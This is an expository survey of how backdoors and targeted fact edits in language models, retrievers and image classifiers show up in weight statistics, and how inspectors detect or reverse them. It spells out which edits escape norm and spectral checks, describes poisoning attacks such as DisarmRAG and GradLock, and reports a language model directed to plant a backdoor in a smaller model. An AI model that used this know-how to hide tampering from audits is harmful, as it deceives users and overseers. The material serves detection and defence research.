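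The threshold also depends on the shape of the bulk. It is above zero in the example because the singular values thin out towards the top of their range. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also work out the case of a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all exactly 1 and whose threshold is zero. A rank-one edit of size 0.01 raises the largest singular value to 1.005, while the others stay near 1 or fall below it, so even this tiny edit stands out.

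Their theorem also requires the edit to be independent of the matrix. ROME's edits are not, because the residual r contains the old value Wk and the key comes from the model's own neurons. An edit that lines up with an existing strong direction can have a much larger effect. Suppose the example matrix had a singular value of 10 and the 1% edit lined up exactly with its direction. The singular value would rise to 10.82, the most that Weyl's inequality allows, and the norm would rise by 0.13%, about 25 times as much as in the orthogonal case. The opposite edit would lower both.

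A more basic limit is that a targeted edit needn't be small. "Targeted" describes what the edit does to the model's answers, while its size depends on the residual and the key:

‖ΔW‖ = |r| × |C⁻¹k| / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

A long residual makes the edit larger. Using C also makes it larger, because avoiding the directions that ordinary text uses requires a larger change in other directions. In the two-neuron example, using C made the edit 28% larger than the smallest one that would have worked.

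Standard methods also make the new answer more probable than it needs to be. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 39% for facts learned in training, but 98% for facts inserted with a batched version of ROME. The average for inserted facts fell to 47% when they stopped the search for v\* as soon as the new answer became the most likely one. An edit made this way would probably have a shorter residual and so change the weights less, though they adopted early stopping to protect the model's other abilities, not to hide edits.

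Some edits are large enough to dominate the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between ROME's ΔW and the top singular direction of the edited matrix. It was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3. The same editing method can therefore produce the top singular direction in one model and be much harder to see in another, and nobody can tell which from the rank of the edit alone.

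### Growth under repeated editing

Many small edits can add up to a visible change. If each edit has 1% of the original matrix's norm, and all the edits are orthogonal to the original and to one another, their squared norms add. The matrix's norm then rises by 0.5% after 100 edits, 5% after 1,000 and 41% after 10,000. If all 10,000 edits pointed in the same direction, the norm would end up about 100 times as large.

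Measured growth lies between these extremes. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100, changing one matrix in each of layers 4 to 8. The norms of the edited matrices rose to more than 10 times their original values with MEMIT and roughly doubled with AlphaEdit. The matrices in neighbouring layers kept their original norms, so the edited ones stood out in a plot of norm against layer. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL also always increased under all four methods tested, including ROME.

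Growth as large as MEMIT produced also damages the model. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B raised layer 8's share of the combined size of these outputs from 1% to almost 40%. The five edited layers together supplied 85%, leaving only 15% for all the other layers. A user would probably notice that such a model wasn't working properly before checking its weights.

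Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the growth to a feedback loop. After earlier edits enlarge W, the next search finds a longer v\*, which by their formula enlarges W again. In their experiments with MEMIT on Llama 3 and GPT-J, the norm of W grew roughly exponentially with the number of edits. Rescaling every v\* to a fixed length, measured on the unedited model, broke the loop and kept the norm close to its starting value.

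Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, prove upper limits on the growth that depend on how a method treats earlier edits. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number for methods that protect the earlier keys. It stays constant for a new method that gives the same result as making all the edits at once. These limits appear to rule out exponential growth, but they assume that keys and residuals stay below a fixed size. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow along with the weights as a model nears collapse, and the residuals do grow in the feedback loop.

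With the new method, even thousands of edits leave a modest trace. The table gives the norms of the edited matrices in Qwen3-8B.

| Layer | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 212 | 25% |
| 5 | 177 | 189 | 7% |
| 6 | 181 | 189 | 4% |
| 7 | 182 | 192 | 5% |
| 8 | 191 | 214 | 12% |

Over the same 9,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, and after the last edit it still gave the new answer for 91.3% of the edited facts. An inspector with both versions would immediately see that the norm of the layer 4 matrix had grown by 25%. An inspector with only the later version would have no obvious reason to suspect that matrix, because its norm is 189 and those of its neighbours are 189 and 192.

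An attacker needs far fewer than 10,000 edits. Youssef and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single malicious edit biased a model, and norm growth doesn't help find a single edit.

Some changes leave the spectrum unchanged, however large or numerous they are. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) confirms that additive methods such as ROME substantially raise the norm and the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It compares them with repeatedly multiplying the weight matrix W by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect its outputs without stretching them. Apart from rounding, this changes none of the singular values, so every spectral statistic of W stays the same. Yet after one random rotation of a large matrix, the difference from the original, ΔW, has a norm about 1.4 times that of W.

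## Experiments that measured the footprint of targeted edits

In theory, a small edit barely changes the statistics of a full weight matrix. Three groups of researchers have planted changes in real models and measured the traces. None of them reports in much detail how much untampered models differ on the same statistics, so their results are better evidence of the size of the traces than of whether an inspector could detect them.

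### The spectrum of an edited retriever

Many chatbots use a retriever, a smaller model that searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the language model. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) edited a public retriever called Contriever. When a user asked a chosen question, the edited version also returned an instruction telling the language model to trust the documents it received, some of which the attacker had falsified. GPT-4o mini then gave the attacker's answer to 94% of the target questions, compared with 48% for the best attack that altered only the documents. Searches on other questions worked almost as well as before. On one standard collection, the share of relevant documents among the top 100 results fell from 77.3% to 76.2%.

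The edit adds a low-rank change to some of Contriever's weight matrices. To test whether an inspector could notice it, Dai and colleagues compared the spectra of the edited matrices with those of the original Contriever and Contriever-MS, a version trained further on search data. They assumed the inspector already knew which layers to check, which makes the edit harder to hide.

| Statistic | Contriever | Contriever-MS | Edited Contriever |
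|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (concentration) | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Cumulative energy, top 4 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Cumulative energy, top 8 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Cumulative energy, top 32 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
| KL divergence of the edited version from this one | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| JS divergence of the edited version from this one | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | |

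Dai and colleagues conclude that the spectra are indistinguishable. The first four rows do match to two decimal places, but rounding could hide large differences. A sharpness reported as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so one model's value could be almost three times another's. The figures after the ± signs give the spread among the edited layers of a single model, not the spread among clean models, which two references are too few to estimate well. An inspector who flagged every model that scored higher than both references would wrongly flag about one clean model in three.

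The two divergences are more sensitive, and neither is zero. If every singular value's share of the total had risen or fallen by the same proportion, a KL divergence of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ would mean each share changed by a little under 1%. Whether that is a lot depends on how much legitimate training changes the same spectrum, but the obvious comparison, the divergence between Contriever and Contriever-MS, is missing.

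The published figures only loosely constrain the divergence between the two references. Small JS divergences behave roughly like squared distances, and the edited retriever is almost equally far from both references. Two explanations fit the table. The honest training might have hardly moved the spectrum. If it moved the spectrum in a direction unrelated to the edit, the squared distances would add up, and the divergence between the references would be only about 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, one eightieth of the edit's. The edit would then stand out clearly despite its small divergence. Alternatively, the honest training might have moved the spectrum in the same direction as the edit and twice as far. The divergence between the references would then be about 32 × 10⁻⁶, and the edit would be well within benign variation.

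The experiment also doesn't show whether the spectral statistics would reveal even a badly damaged model. Dai and colleagues tried cruder ways of tampering with the retriever, including training it directly, which cut the share of relevant documents found in one collection by 77%. They give search results for these versions but no spectral statistics. The spectral tables also have only one column for the edited retriever, although Dai and colleagues edited two other kinds of retriever and made versions of Contriever that targeted up to 25 questions at once. Those versions lost more search quality, and their spectra may have changed more too.

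All of these statistics describe the full matrices. Dai and colleagues did not examine ΔW, although Contriever is public and anyone who suspects that a copy has been edited can compute ΔW by subtracting the original weights.

They also did not look at the singular vectors, which an edit can change even if the singular values look normal. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reports that Youssef and colleagues could undo edits to language models by removing the top singular directions of the edited matrix, which moved the output back towards the original model's. Those edits changed facts, and a retriever edited by a different method may behave differently.

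### How large eighteen edits were

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the weight change, ΔW. They gave a language model, DeepSeek Flash, a copy of a smaller model and a written description of a backdoor, and let it work out how to change the weights without any training. The smaller model labelled reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make it label a positive review negative if the section sign, §, stood alone at the end of the prompt.

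The researchers ran 18 sessions, three for each combination of three small models and two sets of reviews (films from IMDb and businesses from Yelp). On average, the backdoor worked on 99.2% of positive reviews of the kind used for editing. In 17 sessions the editor made what Liu, Xu and colleagues call a dense edit, a rank-one change that altered nearly every weight in one matrix (two matrices in one session). In the other session it rewrote a single neuron.

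The paper's main measure is the "max relative norm" shift, which is the largest value of ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖ across the model's matrices, where W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. An inspector needs the original weights to compute it. The norm of the matrix itself changes far less, and even a shift of 8.6% raises that norm by only 0.37% if the edit is orthogonal to W.

| Model | Smallest dense edit | Largest dense edit | Dense edits under 1% | Random-matrix threshold |
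|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.91% | 7.56% | 1 of 6 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.29% | 8.63% | 4 of 5 | 1.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.37% | 4.06% | 5 of 6 | 1.5% |

The last column is calculated from the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, not taken from the paper. Under these formulas, a small enough edit to a random matrix leaves its largest singular value where it was. For a matrix that isn't square, the threshold, as a share of the matrix's norm, is 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of weights. Thirteen of the 17 dense edits fall below it. This is only a prediction, because trained matrices aren't random and Liu, Xu and colleagues computed no spectral statistics, but anyone with the edited models could test it.

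Edit sizes vary widely even for the same task. Two sessions on Llama with film reviews produced edits of 0.29% and 8.63%, a thirtyfold difference. The smaller edit worked on 92% of positive reviews and the larger on 99%. The editor was instructed to aim for the smallest changes that worked, so the typical edit in this study may be smaller than it would be without that instruction.

An edit that changes very few weights can still be conspicuous, even in a statistic of the whole matrix. The single-neuron edit changed 6,144 of Llama's 1.24 billion weights, or 0.0005%, but its relative norm shift was 8.58%, the second largest of the 18. The 6,144 weights are divided equally among the three feed-forward matrices of the last layer, and the 8.58% comes from one of them, in which the editor replaced one row out of 8,192. A typical row accounts for about 1.1% of such a matrix's norm, so the new row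 must be roughly eight times as long as a typical one. If the rest of the matrix were random, a row that long would raise the largest singular value to about 2.7 times its previous value.

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the edits evade simple weight statistics "at either extreme". The dense edits have small norms but change millions of weights, while the single-neuron edit has a large norm but changes few weights, so a check on only one of these quantities would miss some of the edits. That seems right, but the researchers didn't run such a check. They set no threshold and measured no benign fine-tunes, so "under 1%" describes the size of an edit and doesn't show that it passed a test.

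Other researchers found that Nous-Hermes, a legitimate fine-tune of Llama-2-7b, differed from it by about 2% of the size of the weights. As a rough comparison, 13 of the 17 dense edits are smaller than that, so size alone would probably not distinguish them from ordinary fine-tuning.

The location of the edits might reveal them. Full fine-tuning usually changes most of a model's matrices, but in 16 of the 18 sessions the editor changed exactly one and left every other weight identical to the original. Comparing digests tensor by tensor would expose all 18 edits and identify the altered matrices. It would also flag every honest fine-tune, but an uploader who claims to offer an unmodified copy could not explain a mismatch. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend signed records of a model's origin and digests of its files, among other safeguards.

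They recommend them partly because the edits hardly changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. The average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 percentage points, and perplexity worsened slightly, by 0.43%. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, scores fell by an average of 0.9 points when the answer's format didn't matter.

A few edits had larger effects than these averages suggest. In one Qwen session, the editor chose a layer in the middle of the model and needed a 7.56% shift to make the backdoor work. The edited model scored 6.25 points lower on GSM8K. Of 512 problems, it failed 50 that the original had solved and solved 18 that the original had failed. The 8.63% edit to Llama raised perplexity by 3.9%. The single-neuron edit had almost the same relative norm shift, but the table shows no change in its GSM8K score or perplexity. The size of ΔW was therefore a poor predictor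 of how much an edit disturbed the rest of the model.

### Image classifiers with pictures stored in their weights

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger change, made to image classifiers rather than language models, that leaks private training pictures. The method, GradLock, is hidden in a tampered training tool. When somebody uses the tool to train a classifier, it copies some of the training pictures into weights near the end of the network and stops training from overwriting them. Anyone who later downloads the model and knows where to look can extract the pictures. At the default setting, the tool freezes about 49% of the weights in the layer it uses, and the classifier's accuracy falls by about 0.2%.

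The researchers looked for statistical traces in 60 ResNet-18 classifiers. For each of three datasets, they trained ten clean models and ten with GradLock. The table gives the averages, with the clean models first in each pair. Entropy describes the distribution of the weights' values, not their singular values. D is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions.

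| Dataset | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Entropy | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.033 / 0.049 | 0.221 / 0.237 | 4.86 / 5.08 | 0.043 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.002 / −0.003 | 0.214 / 0.106 | 4.99 / 4.54 | 0.158 |
| CelebA (faces) | −0.017 / −0.019 | 0.201 / 0.221 | 4.84 / 4.97 | 0.035 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly stay within the normal variation between training runs. The table doesn't support this for Imagenette, where the standard deviation of the weights halved. Two bell curves with those standard deviations would have a D of about 0.16, so the narrower spread accounts for nearly all of the reported D of 0.158. Perhaps the standard deviation also varies by a factor of two among clean Imagenette models, but the paper gives only the average of the ten.

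For digits and faces, D is much smaller, though again there is nothing to compare it with. Researchers usually convert D into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. Kim and colleagues don't report p-values, but they wouldn't have helped much. With a million weights in each sample, each treated as an independent observation, any D above about 0.002 would count as significant at the usual 5% level, so two models that nobody had tampered with would probably fail the test too.

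The value of D between pairs of clean models would be more useful. The researchers had the data to calculate it, since ten clean models per dataset make 45 such pairs. For face classifiers, a D of 0.035 would be unremarkable if clean pairs typically had a D of 0.03, but the tampered models would be easy to pick out if clean pairs had a D of 0.005. The SilentCall experiments on language models included a benign baseline of this kind.

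Kim and colleagues didn't examine ΔW, and someone who downloads a GradLock model couldn't do so either, because the tampering takes place during the model's initial training and there is no clean original to subtract. An inspector could only compare the model with clean models of the same kind. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a more rigorous analysis of the weight distribution might flag the stored pictures, but they doubt that inspectors will often have enough reference models to build a reliable detector. Even with ten clean models for the right dataset, an inspector who flagged only models that scored higher than all ten would have a false-positive rate of about 9%.

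## Finding an edit by looking at rows, directions and differences

An edit can be hard to detect in a statistic of a whole matrix but obvious in one of the matrix's rows or directions. Checking rows and directions works best when the inspector has the original model and can subtract its weights, because this leaves zero for every weight the edit didn't change.

### Scoring rows one by one

Once the inspector has ΔW, they can measure the length of each row (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and look for rows much longer than the rest. A row's z-score is its length minus the average length, divided by the standard deviation of the lengths. Tanveer flags any row with a z-score above 3.

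The backdoor that Tanveer planted in Phi-2 changed 6,092 weights in the embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for each token, and the output projection matrix, which gives every token a score as the possible next word. The whole change has a length of 0.346. Phi-2's embedding has 51,200 rows and 2,560 columns, so if its weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, its Frobenius norm would be about 229. Even if the entire change were in the embedding, at right angles to the original weights, it would raise the norm by only about 0.0001%. The row check flagged three rows, at least one in each matrix, and the highest z-score was 226.

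Running the model on ordinary text revealed almost nothing. On eight reference prompts, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities averaged 0.000015. For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on the same data with different random seeds, and the two copies differed by 0.057, almost 4,000 times as much. GPT-2 is a much smaller model, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The test may have revealed so little partly because a row of the embedding has no effect unless its token appears in the text. For the same reason, an inspector can look up the token for a flagged row and try it as a trigger.

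A z-score of 226 mainly reflects the number of rows in the matrix. If one row out of n has changed and the others are identical to the original, that row's z-score is √(n − 1), however large or small the change. For 51,200 rows, this is 226.27, the score Tanveer reports. Flipping a single bit in the same row would have given the same score. The highest score for an edited Qwen2.5-3B was 104.91, the maximum possible for a matrix with 11,008 rows, although the backdoor in that model did not work.

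When nothing else in the model has changed, the z-score adds little to plain subtraction, which already shows that only three rows differ. The z-score becomes useful when further training has moved every row a little. Suppose a fine-tune had also shifted each of Phi-2's weights by about 0.0004 in a random direction, moving each row by about 0.02. If the three edited rows shared the backdoor's change equally, each would have moved by 0.2, ten times as far, and would still stand out clearly.

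Tanveer also ran a spectral check, which flags a ΔW whose change lies mostly in one direction. It flagged one of Phi-2's two altered matrices. A matrix with one changed row has a ΔW of rank one, so its whole change lies in one direction, while two changed rows usually make two directions. The two matrices had three flagged rows between them, so the one the spectral check missed presumably had two changed rows. That seems to have been the output projection, where the strongest direction accounted for about 74% of the change, apparently too little to trigger the check. Across seven edited models, the spectral check flagged 34 of the 40 altered matrices and the row check flagged all 40.

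### A harmless fine-tune that also looks odd

The tests on those 40 matrices measure how often the checks detect a change, but not how often they give false positives. The best evidence on false positives comes from the three models derived from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Tanveer's rule flagged all three, including one that was a benign adaptation.

| Model | Matrices changed | Highest row z-score |
|---|---|---|
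| Edited feed-forward matrices | 3 | 20.43 |
| Poisoned training data | 196 | 14.64 |
| Benign adaptation | 196 | 14.08 |

With a threshold of 3, this outcome was almost inevitable. If row lengths followed a normal distribution, about one row in 740 would exceed the threshold by chance. That is five or six rows in a matrix of 4,096, and over a thousand across nearly 200 matrices of that size. A score of 14 is too high to be chance, but honest training changes some rows much more than others. The threshold would have to be above 14.08 to let this model through, and a threshold of 15 would miss the poisoned one.

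The poisoned and benign models are almost impossible to tell apart on these figures. The small gap between 14.64 and 14.08 may be unrelated to the backdoor, because the poisoned model trained on twice as many examples (2,599 against 1,299). The directly edited model is easier to recognize, mostly because only three of its matrices differ from the original. If its maker had also fine-tuned it, nearly every matrix would differ, and the inspector would have to rely on the gap between 20.43 and 14.08, with only one benign model for comparison.

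### The strongest directions of the difference

Row scores are best suited to edits that change only a few rows. A ROME edit usually changes every row, each by a different multiple of the same list of numbers, so the singular value decomposition of ΔW is better suited to finding it. When Tanveer made a ROME-style edit to GPT-2, the decomposition put all of the change into one direction. The highest row z-score was 16.95, which was above the threshold but not much higher than the benign adaptation's.

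Training can produce a similar pattern. Each step of gradient descent on a single input a adds a column vector times the row aᵀ to the weight matrix. Repeating the step changes the column but not the row, so the total change has rank one and its input direction is a. Poisoned examples differ but share a trigger, so their changes should share a direction too.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned this idea into a monitoring method called WeightWatch. It has three steps:

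1. Subtract the base model and decompose ΔW for two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations, the lists of numbers passing through the model.
3. Flag any later input that goes outside the recorded range in any direction, then widen the range to include it.

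The false-positive rate falls as the method processes more conversations. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates were under 1%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, made with LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned human-feedback training. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%. That model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations and so had already widened the range that WeightWatch treated as normal. Repeating the experiment with made-up trigger words raised the figure only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

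The backdoor isn't always in the strongest direction. One of the models, trojan5, refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. An inspector who looked only at the top direction of each ΔW would have missed it, and a statistic such as concentration, which depends on the top direction's share, might not have revealed it either.

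Experiments that change these directions provide further evidence that they affect a model's behaviour. Other researchers had trained a model called Zephyr-RMU to forget hazardous biology, which cut its score on a test of that knowledge from 63.7% to 31.2%. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from its activations as it ran, the score recovered to 56.2%. They first had to loosen the method, which made it flag 8.5% of ordinary inputs.

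They also examined ordinary chat models from three developers by running a million conversations through each and looking at which conversations produced extreme values. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions seemed to involve emoji, compared with two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, emoji appeared in 50% of Qwen's answers, 6% of Llama's and 26% of OLMo's. The method correctly identified the model that used emoji most, but the number of directions didn't predict the order of the other two. The method found no political directions in OLMo, although politics made up 2% to 4% of the training examples sampled.

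Only the first step of WeightWatch works from the weights alone. The decomposition gives a list of unlabeled directions, and finding out what they do requires running the model on text that activates them. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger. The method is better suited to catching somebody who uses a backdoor than to clearing a model before anyone runs it.

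### The same method without subtraction

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned matrices without subtracting the base model's weights. They tested this on five Llama 2 models, including trojan5, that had backdoors planted during human-feedback training. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged.

| Model | With subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
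| trojan1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | under 1% | about 10% |

Detection was perfect for only two of the five models, and with a much higher false-positive rate. For trojan1 and trojan4, the method flagged a smaller share of triggered prompts than of ordinary ones. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the models' random starting weights is the cause. More generally, the 20 strongest directions of a full matrix can all belong to the original model, leaving out the backdoor's.

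The reference here was the plain Llama 2 base model, so ΔW included the models' entire safety training as well as the backdoor. Subtraction still worked. Keeping 20 directions for each matrix and checking each one separately probably helped, because the backdoor didn't have to be the largest change to be found.

### Reading the edited fact from the difference

For edits made by ROME and related methods, ΔW can also reveal what the edit was about. Sun and colleagues developed this as a privacy attack. If somebody edited a model to remove Alice's phone number, for example, an attacker with both versions could use the difference to discover that the edit concerned Alice. An inspector could use the same procedure to investigate a suspicious change.

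It relies on the formula for a ROME edit, in which every row of ΔW is a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹. Here k is the key that represents the edited subject, and C describes how the neurons respond to ordinary text. Multiplying ΔW by C cancels C⁻¹ and leaves rows that are multiples of kᵀ. In the earlier example with two neurons, C had 9 and 1 on its diagonal, the key was (1, 1), and ΔW was r × (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying by C gives r × (0.9, 0.9), whose rows are multiples of the key.

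The key is only a list of numbers, so the subject that produces it still has to be found. Sun and colleagues run the original model on a list of candidate names, each in the same generic sentence, and rank them by how closely their keys match the recovered direction. They don't need the sentence used for the edit, because the words around a name have very little effect on its key. If an edit inserted many facts at once, the rank of ΔW gives the number of facts, and the singular value decomposition of ΔW times C gives a set of directions that the right keys should fit.

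To find out what the edit changed about the subject, they compare how certain the two models are of the next word. For each candidate sentence, they calculate the entropy H of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure, and then the score

(H before − H after) / H after

If the entropy falls from 3 to 0.1 for "Alice's phone number is" and from 3 to 2 for "Alice lives in", the scores are 29 and 0.5, so the edit probably concerned the phone number. The method works because editing methods tend to make the model give the new answer a probability close to 1.

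On Llama3-8B-Instruct, Sun and colleagues recovered over 99% of the edited subjects, and the recovered sentences had a semantic similarity of 88% to the true ones. They worked under favourable conditions, however, because they had both versions of the weights, knew which editing method was used, and had candidate lists that contained the right answers. Someone looking for a backdoor would need a list that included the trigger. Legitimate fine-tuning on top of the edit would also complicate the procedure, because ΔW would no longer have a low rank that reveals the number of edited facts.

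### Looking for traces without the original

Youssef and colleagues tried to find and undo edits using only the edited model. Most of their experiments use ROME to change one fact by editing one matrix.

One of their checks uses only the weights and needs no examples to learn from. It averages the cosine similarity of every pair of rows in a matrix. A ROME edit adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to every row, which can make the rows more similar. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two GPT models they tested, over 80% of the multiples had the same sign, so most rows moved in the same direction. The average similarity rose by a factor of more than 175 for some edits to GPT-2 XL and more than 25 for some edits to GPT-J. The edited matrix stood out from those of all the other layers, so an inspector could have found it without the original weights.

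In Llama 3 8B, about half the multiples were positive and half negative, and the check found nothing because the effects cancelled in the average. With an even split, half the pairs of rows move together and half move apart. If 80% of the rows move one way and 20% the other, 68% of pairs move together and 32% move apart, which leaves a surplus of 36 percentage points.

One can also look for the edit among the strongest singular directions of the full matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the top direction nearly matches the edit. In Llama 3, the second, third and fourth directions resemble the edit more than the first does, so the edit seems to be spread over several directions.

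Youssef and colleagues then removed the strongest directions from the edited matrix to see whether the original answers returned. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the one it had produced before editing. The table gives results for 310 edits to each model.

| Model | Reversed by removing one direction | Best result, removing up to 15 | Edits still working with 15 removed |
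|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 24.5% |

Removing an edit is easier than restoring the original answer. In GPT-J, only 2.3% of the edits remained, but about a fifth of the original answers didn't return. Removing directions seems to do little other damage. With 15 directions removed from the edited matrix, Llama 3 did as well on six standard language tasks as it had with the edit in place.

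Removing directions takes no training and no knowledge of the edited fact, but the researchers knew which matrix to treat. They also propose a test that could help find the edited matrix. They removed between 0 and 15 directions from a matrix, had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens each time, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. Llama 3 averaged 1.36 and 1.84.

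The test needs neither the original model nor a guess about the edited fact, but it runs the model 16 times for every passage. The comparison here is between an edited matrix and its unedited version. An inspector without the original would have to judge whether 1.84 is high from other layers or models, where the normal count may differ. A difference between two averages doesn't give the false-positive rate of that judgement.

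### Methods that learn from practice edits

Youssef and colleagues report that a trained model can output the new answer that an edit inserted. Their method, EditScope, needs 600 practice edits with known answers. During training, it swaps each edited matrix into the model, feeds in the same five meaningless tokens every time, and adjusts other weights until the model produces the inserted answer. Because the input never changes, the model can get the answer only from the edited matrix.

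EditScope identified the right answer for 99% of new edits to GPT-2 XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5. On types of fact missing from the training set, its accuracy was between 87% and nearly 100%. Once trained, it doesn't need the original version of the matrix it examines.

However, making the practice edits would normally require an unedited copy of the same model, and anyone who has one can subtract its weights from the downloaded model's and see the change directly. EditScope also produces an answer for any matrix it receives, so it can help explain an edit that an inspector already suspects, but its answer alone doesn't show that an edit exists.

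A simpler classifier, trained on 50 edits of each type, predicted only the type of fact, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. It was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 3% for random guessing among the 30 types.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used practice edits to find weights that many edits depend on. They trained a mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix where the weights should become zero. Training favored masks that made the original answer more probable than the inserted one, removed few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original model's. They trained a separate mask for each combination of three models and two editing methods, with 3,000 practice facts for ROME.

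| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited matrix | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer matches the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Here "reversed" means only that the original answer became more probable than the inserted one, so the last column is the better measure of whether the model went back to its old behaviour. The unseen edits covered the same ten types of fact as the practice edits, so the results don't show how well the masks would work on other types. The masks can also make the model worse at predicting text. For Llama 3.2 with MEMIT edits, perplexity rose from 9.46 to 10.78 after editing, and to 12.53 with the mask.

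According to Holmov and colleagues, the masks work because ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. The edited matrix sends an unusually strong signal to later layers, whose attention steps then concentrate on it. Removing the right weights weakens the signal, and the model gives the old answer again. When the researchers kept the mask on while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on those weights. A shared set of weights would be a natural place to look for unknown edits, but these experiments tested whether edits could be reversed, not whether they could be detected. Training the masks also required the original model's predictions, which an inspector with only the suspect file doesn't have.

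### Why results on older models are too optimistic

The strongest results obtained without the original model for comparison come from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019. The top singular direction nearly coincides with the edit, the rows of the edited matrix visibly line up, and removing one direction undoes 87% of the edits. On Llama 3, released in 2024, the row check fails and removing one direction undoes 5%. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are already two years old, so results on today's open models could differ again.

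ROME appears to disrupt GPT-2 XL more than newer models. In experiments by Holmov and colleagues, an edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, a serious loss of quality, while an edit to Llama 3.2 raised it only from 9.46 to 9.59. At the edited layer in GPT-2 XL, the signal for the new answer was 35 times as strong as the signal for the old one had been, while the increase in Llama 3.2 was modest. An edit that disrupts a model as much as it did GPT-2 XL is easy to find in the weights, and a user might also notice that something was wrong. Edits that leave the model working normally matter more to an inspector.

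Newer editing methods also leave fainter traces. EditScope's accuracy drops to 2% for GPT-2 XL and 3% for Llama 3 on edits made with AlphaEdit, which avoids disturbing other knowledge. Youssef and colleagues could still reverse many of these edits by removing singular directions. Their best results were 81% for GPT-2 XL and 64% for Llama 3, but these required removing 475 and 2,162 directions from each edited matrix, or about 30% and 53% of the total. Edits spread that widely can no longer be recognized by their place near the top of the spectrum.

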